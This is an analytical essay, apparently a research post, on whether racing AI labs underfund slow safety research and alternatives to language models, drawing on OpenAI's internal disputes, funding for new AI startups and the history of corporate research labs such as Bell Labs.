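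A racing lab also has selfish reasons to pay for safety, because it can make products better and bring their release forward. A company is more likely to let an AI agent handle its accounts if the developer can show that the agent won't lie about its work. A low-compute probe that spots harmful requests lets a lab refuse fewer harmless ones. If regulators demand evidence of safety before a release, research that produces the evidence sooner also allows an earlier release.

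A frontier lab may also be able to do more safety research than a careful lab that has fallen behind. Suppose a leading lab has four times as much compute as a smaller one. If the leader uses 6 percent of its compute for safety and the smaller lab uses 20 percent, the leader still uses 20 percent more compute for safety. It also has the most capable models to study, and some problems may appear only in those. Amodei similarly argued that a country's lead of one or two years could allow enough time for interpretability to work before AI became extremely powerful.

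These arguments are reasonable, but they apply to some kinds of safety research much more than others. A racing lab has good reason to fund a detector that a bank will pay for this year, but much less reason to fund a ten-year attempt to understand a whole model, or a study that would most likely show that the lab should delay a release. A race could therefore move money toward safety work with quick commercial benefits while leaving the total safety budget unchanged, and the published share of compute would not reveal the change.

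The argument from size also assumes that the leader will eventually give up some of its lead to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large lead takes more precautions. But a lab that expects its advantage to compound has a reason to delay, because every month of lead it gives up now could be worth more later. And if all the labs reason that they must reach the frontier before they can make it safe, they will reach it sooner and have less time to make it safe.

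### Minimum shares for safety

Several proposals would require labs to reserve a minimum share of their budgets or compute for safety. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also discussed reserving compute for safety. By contrast, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

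A binding minimum would remove one reason for a lab to neglect safety. Suppose one of Gan's three labs raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute by cutting capability research from 50 to 30 percent. By Gan's formulas, it finishes takeoff in 21 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 29 percent. If all three labs make the same change, they all finish in 21 months and each keeps its one-in-three chance, so the only drawback is the delay.

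Labs could also take the compute for safety research from customers. Capability research would then stay on schedule, so a lab could put compute into safety without falling behind, even if its rivals did nothing. Gan finds that taking compute from customers and doing more of the safety work early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the baseline scenario. Which source is better for customers depends on what happens after takeoff. If they would soon receive most of the compute that capability research no longer needs, a delay would deprive them of a lot, and it is better to take the compute from them directly. Otherwise, some of it should come from capability research too.

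But a minimum for safety does not stop labs from racing with the rest of their compute. When Gan requires every lab in the race model to spend 25 percent on safety, they raise capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. The AI Futures Project's second minimum, for customers, would help, because if safety had to receive 25 percent and customers 45 percent, capability research could take no more than 30 percent.

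Any minimum also depends on measuring compute accurately. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every computing job, including the chips it used, and publish the totals. In their example, a lab slows down by cutting capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent and giving 51 percent to customers. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if labs tried hard to mislead the auditors. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research, but if the error is in percentage points, it is as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

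Labs would also have a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Once a lab has to spend 25 percent on safety, it will prefer to count projects that also improve its products, and many of these will be genuine safety research. Dean and Larsen therefore try to define what counts as capability work. A strict definition would exclude useful projects that serve both purposes, while a loose one would let a lab meet the minimum with projects it would have funded anyway. Slow interpretability research would benefit only if the rules reserved funding for it, or if a lab ran out of quicker projects that qualified.

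## New paradigms at large labs and new companies

AI labs publish even less about their spending on new paradigms than about their spending on safety. The best evidence comes from OpenAI. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. By early 2026, people inside OpenAI were complaining that the company neglected research outside language models.

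### Two accounts of OpenAI

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (the article also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether their ideas worked. Staff on the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said that people outside the main bets "always felt like a second-class citizen".

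Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, rejected this description. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still received most of the company's compute and investment, and that OpenAI had hundreds of exploratory projects on questions beyond any single product.

Neither side is neutral, since people who left over a change of strategy are likely to describe it harshly, and Chen was defending decisions he helps make. A refused request is also hard to interpret, because even a fair research chief with 300 competing projects has to refuse many of them. It would help to know how often OpenAI refused language-model projects compared with other projects, before and after the code red.

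Some of the narrowing at OpenAI seems to have come before Gemini 3 and the code red, since one person said the company had wound down projects unrelated to language models over the past year. OpenAI also put more into what it already did well, whereas models of races predict that a lab that falls behind will gamble. A former employee attributed this to the pressure to "have the best model every quarter", which requires "trying to do what you know best". This pressure to win a series of short contests does not depend on anyone expecting a permanent lead.

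Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thought ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users and their habits gave OpenAI a lasting advantage. A lab that agreed with her would have a reason to move money from research to its product, even if it expected rivals to match its models.

### What counts as long-term

Chen and the employees may have been describing the same budget. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute. It uses 10 for the final training of models it will release, 20 for improvements to the next release, 60 for long-range work with language models and 10 for alternatives to them. If it then moves 5 units from the alternatives to the long-range work, its research chief can truthfully say that long-term research still gets 70 units, even though the people working on alternatives have lost half their compute.

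Chen's own example of long-term research was a roadmap toward an automated researcher. That work may be slow and uncertain, but it isn't a new paradigm if OpenAI builds the automated researcher from language models. The goal could even give a lab a reason to postpone work on new paradigms. If people would need three years to develop one, but an automated researcher could arrive in a year and develop it in another six months, the lab would get it sooner by waiting. Waiting would fail if nobody could build the automated researcher without the new paradigm.

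Chen's claim that most compute goes to long-term research is hard to check. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D) and serving users. In dollars, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a total of $16.3 billion for cloud compute. Long-term research would have to make up at least 91 percent of R&D compute to be a majority of that total. Chen may have meant a majority of research compute alone, which is a much lower threshold.

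Only a small part of R&D compute goes to training the models that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies over slightly later periods, they estimate 12.3 percent (Z.ai) and 22.6 percent (MiniMax). The rest goes to test runs at various scales, AI-generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never release.

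The remaining 90 percent at OpenAI therefore includes much more than exploratory research. A test of a slightly different training recipe might fail, but it could take only days, and success would only produce a better language model. Denain and Wu also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips often sit idle during experiments, so if final training used them twice as efficiently as experiments did, its 9.6 percent of the spending would pay for about 17.5 percent of the calculations.

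OpenAI's accounts for 2024 have a separate category for research, which Epoch AI estimates at $2 billion, compared with $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for serving users. On those figures, research was 29 percent of compute spending. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two.

The employees complained of scarcity at a lab whose computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, had quadrupled in 2025. Work outside language models could have lost up to three-quarters of its share of the lab's compute without the amount it received falling. That work might still have become harder, because a convincing test needs more compute as the best models grow. If a new method has to be tested with 1 percent of the compute used to train the leading model, the test needs four times as much compute when that training run becomes four times as large.

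### Tworek and Pachocki

Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 after nearly seven years. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he hoped to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". He was interested in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Today's language models mostly stop learning once training ends, and further training can damage old skills.

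People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

Pachocki could have reached that view even if his lab had no rivals. In a race, the decision still depends heavily on how likely language models are to succeed. In the earlier example of three labs and two routes to one prize, a lab that doubted the main route had reason to try a much less promising alternative. People who agree about the race can therefore disagree about how much to spend on exploratory research. Pachocki has also called racing ahead at all costs absurd, so the race alone probably doesn't explain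 his refusal.

Tworek is in just as much of a hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he expects AGI by 2029 and considers continual learning one of the last things needed to reach it. He once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, would lead directly to AGI, but no longer does. His success with reasoning models is a good reason to take his next idea seriously, but he has previously misjudged how far an approach would go.

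Tworek gave several reasons why labs avoid risky research. Labs have to keep showing strength to hold on to users and justify the cost of their chips, and rigid divisions between teams make it hard to work on anything that crosses them. He also thinks researchers now earn so much that they won't risk their jobs on a bold project. This fits Manso's finding that people explore more when they won't lose their position over an early failure. OpenAI reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, which could make them a little bolder, though it more likely did so to attract staff.

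### The end of Sora

OpenAI closed the Sora app in March 2026 to cut costs and free compute. Quartz cites a report that the app used about $1 million of computing a day. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, so running the app for a full year at that rate would have used less than 1 percent of the total. The closure therefore freed little of the company's compute, but it also freed staff and managers' attention.

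Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, left in April. He wrote that research like Sora's needs to be insulated from a company's core product priorities. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, announced his departure the same day, and OpenAI moved the group's work into its model, product and infrastructure teams.

Sora is weaker evidence than the dispute over continual learning. It was a consumer app as well as a research project, and much of the $1 million was probably spent on making videos for users. OpenAI for Science used AI as a tool for scientists, so it was not mainly an attempt to replace language models. Both changes fit with OpenAI concentrating on coding tools and business customers before a possible share offering. But Peebles's point applies to any research that shares its funding with a product. If the product fails, the research may lose its funding even if the science is promising.

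### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Tworek thinks all the major labs are refining the same technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart. There is less evidence from the other labs than from OpenAI.

Anthropic protects compute for research as a whole. Epoch AI reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and an estimated $2.7 billion on serving customers, so R&D took about 60 percent of its compute spending. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if customers suffered. But Anthropic could still meet that minimum while moving compute from an unusual project to the next Claude model.

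Tworek praised Anthropic for its focus and for achieving so much in coding with less compute and a smaller team than OpenAI. This praise is in some tension with his complaint that labs are too alike. Anthropic gained ground on OpenAI mainly by getting better at the established approach, which suggests that a lab can do well for several years without a new paradigm.

Outsiders cannot separate exploratory research from other work at Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI's estimates for the two labs combine basic research with frontier models, and Epoch isn't sure how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's other businesses.

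Meta and DeepMind have both lost prominent researchers who wanted to try different approaches. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found a company that relies on learning by trial and error instead of from human writing. But LeCun and Silver had pursued these ideas inside large labs for years. A founder may also leave because investors are offering more money and freedom, even if the old employer would have kept funding the work.

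Large labs do some work on continual learning themselves. In November 2025, before Tworek left OpenAI, Google researchers published a design called Nested Learning, in which different parts of a model learn at different speeds so that new material is less likely to overwrite old. The publication shows that Google has people working on the problem, but not how much compute they get.

### How benchmarks favor the established line

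The code red came after OpenAI did badly on benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can use to compare models. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) observe in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that first place on a leaderboard attracts investors, staff and customers. Labs therefore have a strong incentive to build whatever model will top the next leaderboard.

A new paradigm starts at a disadvantage. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the established approach benefits from years of tuned settings, training recipes and specialized software. Someone with a new approach has to rebuild much of this to get a comparable score. For example, researchers had tried neural networks for machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until the mid-2010s, when better chips, data and training methods let neural networks compete.

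Neural networks, now the established approach, had also lost attention in the late 1990s to support vector machines, a rival method that scored better on the benchmarks of the time. But these examples were chosen with hindsight. Many other methods did badly on benchmarks and deserved to disappear, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths of neural translation did eventually show up in benchmark results.

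Continual learning has an extra problem, because most benchmarks test a model that has stopped learning. Suppose one model always scores 80, while another starts at 70 and gains a point for every 100 tasks it does. The second model would score 90 after 2,000 tasks, but it would rank lower in a test on the first day. Its developer could design a test that measured the improvement, but would still have to persuade customers and investors to care about the result.

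Shared benchmarks can also help outsiders. If a small company's unusual model came first on one, everyone would know within days. Lotfi and colleagues note that by mid-2026 the best models had come close to the maximum on many leading benchmarks, which makes a high score less useful for telling them apart. This could make other kinds of research easier to pursue, but so far the usual response has been to write a harder benchmark of the same sort.

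### New companies

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that say they will try other approaches. The largest in the table below is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It set out to build safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial products. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it has raised more than $7 billion.

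Tworek's company, Core Automation, wants to develop new learning algorithms and an architecture that scales better than the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says the company also aims to be the most automated AI lab in the world, starting with its own research. Like the large labs, it therefore hopes that AI will speed up AI research. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts the company's first funding round at $100 million, and Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million more.

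Two other companies have more specific complaints about current methods. Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million according to The Decoder, estimates that current models need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data than people do to learn. It may try to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train nearly all of today's models. Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs told Fortune (2026) that labs were "seeing saturation in the architecture", and wants models that can adapt efficiently to each task. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin launched their own lab in November.

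These sums are small beside a leading lab's budget. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. The last column shows how long each company's money would last at that rate.

| Company | Stated aim | Funding | Time at Anthropic's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
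| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Over $7 billion | 9 weeks |
| Core Automation | New learning algorithms and architectures | $100 million, seeking up to $500 million more | 1 day, or 5 to 6 with the new money |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | $180 million | Under 2 days |
| Noeri | Self-improving AI | $110 million | 1 day |
| Adaption Labs | Models that adapt cheaply | $50 million | Half a day |

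SSI is the only one of the five old enough to judge, but two years after its founding it had released no notable model or research paper. CTech reports that SSI employs only a few dozen people and has largely asked investors to trust Sutskever. Nvidia invested after getting a rare look at SSI's secret research, and said that SSI had reached significant milestones. Nvidia knows the field well, but its praise is not independent because it also sells the chips that SSI will use.

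SSI's funding shows that slow research can attract investment even during a race. The investors might doubt that any leading lab is about to win permanently, or they might be making a long-shot bet on a winner-take-all prize. At SSI's valuation of $32 billion, a 3.2 percent chance of the company becoming worth $1 trillion would be enough to break even, before discounting for the time investors would wait.

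### Can new companies replace what large labs drop?

Comparing total budgets makes the new companies look weaker than they are, because a large lab spends very little of its compute on any one new idea. If Anthropic still puts 60 percent of its compute spending into R&D, its R&D compute comes to about $24 billion a year at the present rate, and 1 percent of that is $240 million. Core Automation could match that 1 percent for about two years with the $500 million it is seeking. A company without customers can also use nearly all its compute for research.

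The harder problem is getting enough compute to test an idea at large scale after it has worked in a small test. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's deal gives SSI about ten times as much compute as before, and is reportedly worth several billion dollars. Few founders could get such a deal without a product or published results. A less famous researcher with an equally good idea might never find out whether it works at scale.

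There are enough chips in the world for such tests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together used less than half. But Kahn and Goldman (2026) explain in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that large labs buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, and that new labs may struggle to get enough.

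New labs also struggle to keep their staff. In January 2026 three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, which had raised about $2 billion, went back to OpenAI. Meta had earlier hired another of its founders, and Gross from SSI. Established companies can offer more cash, and shares that are easier to sell. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI also saw a chance to damage a rival's fundraising. Thinking Machines had mostly worked on adapting existing language models, so the departures are better evidence of how fragile new labs are than of how new paradigms will fare.

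Core Automation has recruited from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which may leave those labs with fewer people who want to try something different. If ten researchers leave a large lab to work on the same idea at a new company, the number of people exploring it stays the same, and the gain comes from the extra compute and time they get there.

Large labs may be content to let others test risky ideas. Suppose a new idea would cost a lab $100 million to test and has a 10 percent chance of working. If a startup is already testing it, the lab can wait and copy it for $20 million if it works. Waiting then costs the lab $2 million on average, plus a tenth of what it would lose by being late. The lab should run its own test only if it would lose more than $980 million by being late. A lab that expects to catch up within months should therefore wait, while one that believes in decisive advantage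 has a reason to test the idea itself. A lab's neglect of new paradigms could be a sign that it does not expect a rival's lead to last.

Copying an idea often costs much less than discovering it. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns what works can skip many of the experiments, and that final training was less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. SSI's secrecy makes it harder to copy, but Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor in SSI, and The Decoder reports that Google has supplied it with large numbers of its own AI chips. Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, also backed Flapping Airplanes. If either company succeeds, Alphabet will benefit as a part-owner, even if Google DeepMind never funded the idea.

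## Other causes of the same budgets

A large lab could neglect new paradigms without expecting anyone to gain a decisive advantage. Its managers might think language models are more promising, or its investors might want revenue soon. It might not have enough chips, or might expect rivals to share the benefit of whatever it discovers. If one of these would have led to the same budget anyway, the belief in decisive advantage doesn't change what the lab funds.

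### Language models have paid well

A lab may concentrate on language models because they keep improving. A person familiar with OpenAI's research said the company treats them as an engineering problem and is "eking out really big gains", according to The Irish Times. On this view, Pachocki's objection to Tworek's project was an ordinary scientific judgment.

Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T's Bell Labs made a similar argument about an earlier generation of company laboratories. In *The decline of unfettered research* (1995), he wrote that he thought companies had stopped letting scientists choose their own problems and turned to short-term work largely because there had never been so many opportunities to apply existing knowledge. He doubted that short-sighted managers were the cause. Companies had long followed different policies, and if unfettered research had been the best one, the companies that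 kept it should have pulled ahead by then. Instead, most fast-growing technology companies seemed to do little long-term research.

Large labs could say the same about language models today, but the models' record partly reflects how much the labs have spent on them. If language models get 95 percent of a lab's research compute and produce 95 percent of its advances, they have produced no more per chip than the lab's other research. A manager who compared only the total number of advances would think language models were 19 times as productive.

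### Investors and revenue

OpenAI has to persuade investors that it will earn enough to justify a valuation of $500 billion. The return they demand works like a discount rate, so it counts most heavily against slow projects, whether or not the company has a rival. If investors want 10 percent a year, a $100 million project that pays off after five years has to bring in $161 million. If they want 20 percent, it has to bring in $249 million, or 54 percent more. For a project that pays off after one year, the same change adds only 9 percent.

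It is less clear whether investors are so impatient. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi cite figures implying that by 2010 people held an American share for only four months on average, but they call the evidence that stock markets make managers short-sighted "hardly conclusive". Odlyzko pointed to Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, which investors valued at $2 billion in 1995 although it was less than two years old, had sold less than $20 million of products and had never made a profit. They were willing to wait because they could see how a popular browser might lead to a large business. Investors may therefore discourage research with no obvious route to revenue more than they discourage slow research in general.

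A belief in decisive advantage can also affect a lab through its investors, even if nobody at the lab holds that belief. If investors paid a high price for the lab's shares because they expect one company to win the whole market, their demand for fast growth comes partly from that belief.

### Too few chips

A patient lab with no rivals would still have to turn down good projects if it couldn't get enough chips. It might also have a good reason to give customers priority. If 100 chips used to serve customers this year earn enough to pay for 150 chips next year, the lab can run an experiment at one and a half times the size by postponing it for a year. If the same is true next year, the lab will have a reason to postpone it again.

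Safety measures can add to the shortage. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system for monitoring its riskiest research, which increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of that work with the same amount of compute.

But a shortage explains why a lab refuses some projects, not which ones it refuses. If OpenAI had cut every project by the same fraction, the share for exploratory research would not have changed. OpenAI's employees said that people working outside language models did worse than others, and a shortage can't explain that unless the lab also had a reason to rank their projects lower.

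### Research that also helps rivals

Economists had an explanation for low spending on basic research well before they had a theory of patent races. Richard Nelson gave it in 1959 in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". A company that makes a basic discovery often can't use most of it, while other companies can. Nelson therefore expected basic research to suit companies with a broad range of technologies, since they could probably use the results "whatever direction the path of research may take".

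Kenneth Arrow developed the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He gave three reasons why a free market would spend too little on research:

- Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against failure, because an insured company would have less reason to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects.
- The inventor can keep only part of the benefit. If tests show that a metal resists heat, other people may think of testing similar metals, and it would be almost impossible to charge them all for the hint.
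- Information costs almost nothing to share, so it does the most good when it is free. But if it is free, nobody earns anything by producing it.

Arrow thought the shortfall would be greatest for basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research.

Suppose a discovery would cost one lab $12 million and be worth $10 million to each of three labs, including the one that pays. The paying lab would lose $2 million, so it should not fund the discovery, even though the three labs together would gain $18 million. It should fund the discovery if it could keep the whole $30 million benefit.

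This explanation conflicts with a belief in decisive advantage, because a lab that expects its lead to last should also expect to keep most of the benefit of its discoveries. Some safety research is an exception, since every lab benefits if a new way of detecting deception prevents a catastrophe.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of his 1959 article. He had changed his mind about how separate basic research is from practical work, partly after studying the invention of the transistor. Much basic research begins with a practical puzzle, such as why a device works. Interpretability research, for example, studies a product that labs already sell. A lab may therefore use more of the results itself than the 1959 article suggests.

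AI labs can also keep discoveries secret, although Arrow noted that people carry information when they change employers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Companies may be doing less of the research they used to publish, or doing as much and publishing less of it.

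### The decline of science in large companies

American companies cut back on research long before the race to build advanced AI. According to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023), research fell from about 30 percent of business spending on R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, and development made up the rest. In the 1960s, the chemical company DuPont published more articles in a leading chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Its scientists published 749 articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015, while its patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012.

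Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied about 4,600 listed companies between 1980 and 2006. Those already publishing in the early 1980s went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. Most of the decline was in highly cited papers and papers in the best journals. IBM's yearly papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

Companies might have cut research because it had become more expensive or less useful to them. To find out which, Arora and colleagues looked at how much investors and buyers of companies would pay for scientific expertise. If research had become more expensive, a company's existing expertise should have become more valuable, because it would cost more to replace. They found that it had become less valuable, while patents had kept their value. Research therefore seems to have become less profitable for the companies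 that did it, although inventors were using science as much as before.

One possible reason is the problem that Nelson and Arrow described. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, counted how often patents cited companies' scientific papers. Companies did more research when their own patents used it and less when rivals' patents did. The two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but rivals' citations were twice as common by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that rivals' use of research causes companies to cut it.

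Suppose a research program costs a company 10, saves it 14 on its own inventions and helps rivals take 2 from its profits. The company gains 2. If the savings rise to 16 but the loss to rivals rises to 7, the company loses 1 and should stop funding the program, even though the research has become more useful to both the company and its rivals.

The decline in corporate research affected many industries, including old ones such as chemicals, where probably few people expected one company to win permanently. Large cuts in research can therefore happen without a belief in decisive advantage. But these companies did have rivals, and Arora and colleagues list growing competition as a possible cause, so the decline doesn't show that the cuts would have happened without competition.

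Rewarding the winner of a technological competition may even have encouraged companies to do research. During the Cold War, the US government often rewarded the company with the best technology by buying its finished product without inviting other bids. Such purchases fell from almost 60 percent of government contracts in 1980 to about 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Arora and Belenzon think this drop may have contributed to the decline of scientific research in companies, because a guaranteed buyer had made early research less risky.

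More recent figures are less gloomy. Businesses funded 35 percent of US basic research in 2023, up from 21 percent in 2012, according to the US National Science Foundation's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. That share could rise even if companies were spending a smaller part of their own budgets on basic research. Arora and Belenzon also name AI as a field where company research still flourishes.

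### Bell Labs

Bell Labs belonged to the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T managed until 1984. The Bell System provided about 85 percent of American local and long-distance telephone service and made 82 percent of telephone equipment, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Work at Bell Labs won nine Nobel Prizes and produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

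Bell Labs could give scientists time. After John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of a semiconductor were blocking electric fields, the lab encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study these electrons. Their work led to the first transistor more than a year later. In a letter to Physics Today, *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Michael Riordan argued that Bell Labs could afford this freedom because AT&T had a regulated monopoly. The local telephone companies also paid a license fee that helped fund research. This fits the theory that a leader with no rivals close behind can return to slow research.

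AT&T was also slow to use the results. Butler (2010), replying to Riordan, agreed that the monopoly had made basic research affordable but added that AT&T often waited to introduce its scientists' inventions. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) says that the company had little reason to innovate quickly and never adopted some of the lab's technologies.

The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. Over the next ten years, the number of papers that Bell's scientists submitted to two leading physics journals fell by half, according to the American Physical Society's *What Has Happened to Research at Industrial Laboratories?* IBM was not broken up, but its submissions fell by a factor of 2.5. The loss of the monopoly may therefore explain only part of Bell's decline. Some of the change was probably a move away from physics, since IBM's total output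 of scientific papers grew for most of that time.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that the breakup of Bell cut its successor companies' patents by 24 percent, with no fall in their most important inventions, while total American patents in telecommunications rose by 19 percent. Inventors also worked on about 9 percent more types of technology within the field. Competition thus seems to have increased variety, even though the formerly secure company patented less. But patents mostly cover inventions that are close to practical use, so they are a poor measure of how the breakup affected research that might have become useful decades later.

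An AI lab with a decisive advantage might not behave like AT&T, whose regulators let it recover research costs from telephone customers. Arrow argued that an ordinary monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer because the invention would partly replace the monopolist's existing profits. The same is true of the incumbent in Reinganum's model.

### Telling the causes apart

The five causes lead to similar budgets in normal times, but the cause that matters most should affect how a lab responds when its circumstances change. The table shows how we expect each change to affect the share of research compute used for slow exploratory work.

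| Main cause | Lab falls behind | Lab gains a secure lead | Lab gets more compute | Lab expects rivals to slow too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in decisive advantage | Falls, unless the lab can no longer win with its established line | Rises | Little change if rivals also get more | Rises |
| Language models pay better | Little change, unless a rival has found something better | Little change | Little change until language models stop improving | Little change |
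| Investors and revenue | Falls | Rises if revenue looks safe | Little change | Rises slightly |
| Too few chips | Falls if the lab loses income | Rises if the lead brings in more chips | Rises | Little change |
| Rivals share the benefit | Falls, because the lab can copy the leader | Rises | Little change | Little change |

The first two columns don't help much in identifying the cause, because several causes have the same effect. For example, we would expect OpenAI's "code red" from a lab that feared permanent defeat, but also from one worried about next year's revenue.

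A joint slowdown would be more informative, because it would affect a racing lab and an impatient one differently. In the earlier example of a winner-take-all race, the established line was worth 0.154 and exploring for a year was worth 0.117. A lab with no rivals would have the same figures if its investors demanded an unrealistic 110 percent a year. Suppose an agreement halves the speed at which any lab can finish, while a test of a new idea still takes a year. For the racing lab, exploring is now worth 0.184 and the established line 0.143, so it should switch to exploring. For the lab with impatient investors, the established line is still worth slightly more, at 0.083 compared with 0.080 for exploring.

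Even a joint slowdown could not show that a lab believed in *decisive* advantage, because a lab that expected its lead to last only six months would also have less reason to hurry. To isolate the effect of the belief, we would need to compare labs that face similar rivals and have similar amounts of compute but disagree about how long a lead will last. We would also need to know how much each lab spends on slow research. The closest figure so far is Anthropic's estimate of the share it devoted to safety in one week.

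On present evidence, the other four causes could together produce the same budgets, so the belief isn't needed to explain what labs fund. The belief could still be adding to a tendency that already exists.

### DeepSeek's release

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response, and that more compute was now more important than ever. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of the month, but Altman had said before R1 came out that it was a couple of weeks away.

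DeepSeek's R1 gave believers in decisive advantage a reason to doubt that leads last, because it showed that a rival could catch up within months. But anyone who still believed that leads last also had a reason to hurry, since there was now another fast competitor. Dario Amodei seems to have kept the belief, because his remark about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage comes from an essay he wrote about DeepSeek that month.

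Faster releases also fit the other explanations. OpenAI had users and investors to reassure. DeepSeek's R1 was itself a language model, so its success was another reason to think that research on language models could still produce large gains. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and a lab whose work is easy to copy has less reason to fund basic research.

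The shortage of chips fits the evidence less well. DeepSeek had reported using far less compute than American labs were thought to need, so those labs could have concluded from R1 that they had compute to spare for other research. But Altman concluded that OpenAI needed more. His conclusion is only weak evidence against the shortage as a cause, because a method that makes each chip more productive can also make a lab want more chips. Without knowing how OpenAI divided its research compute before and after R1, we can't tell which cause mattered most, or whether exploratory research lost any compute.

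### OpenAI's training pauses

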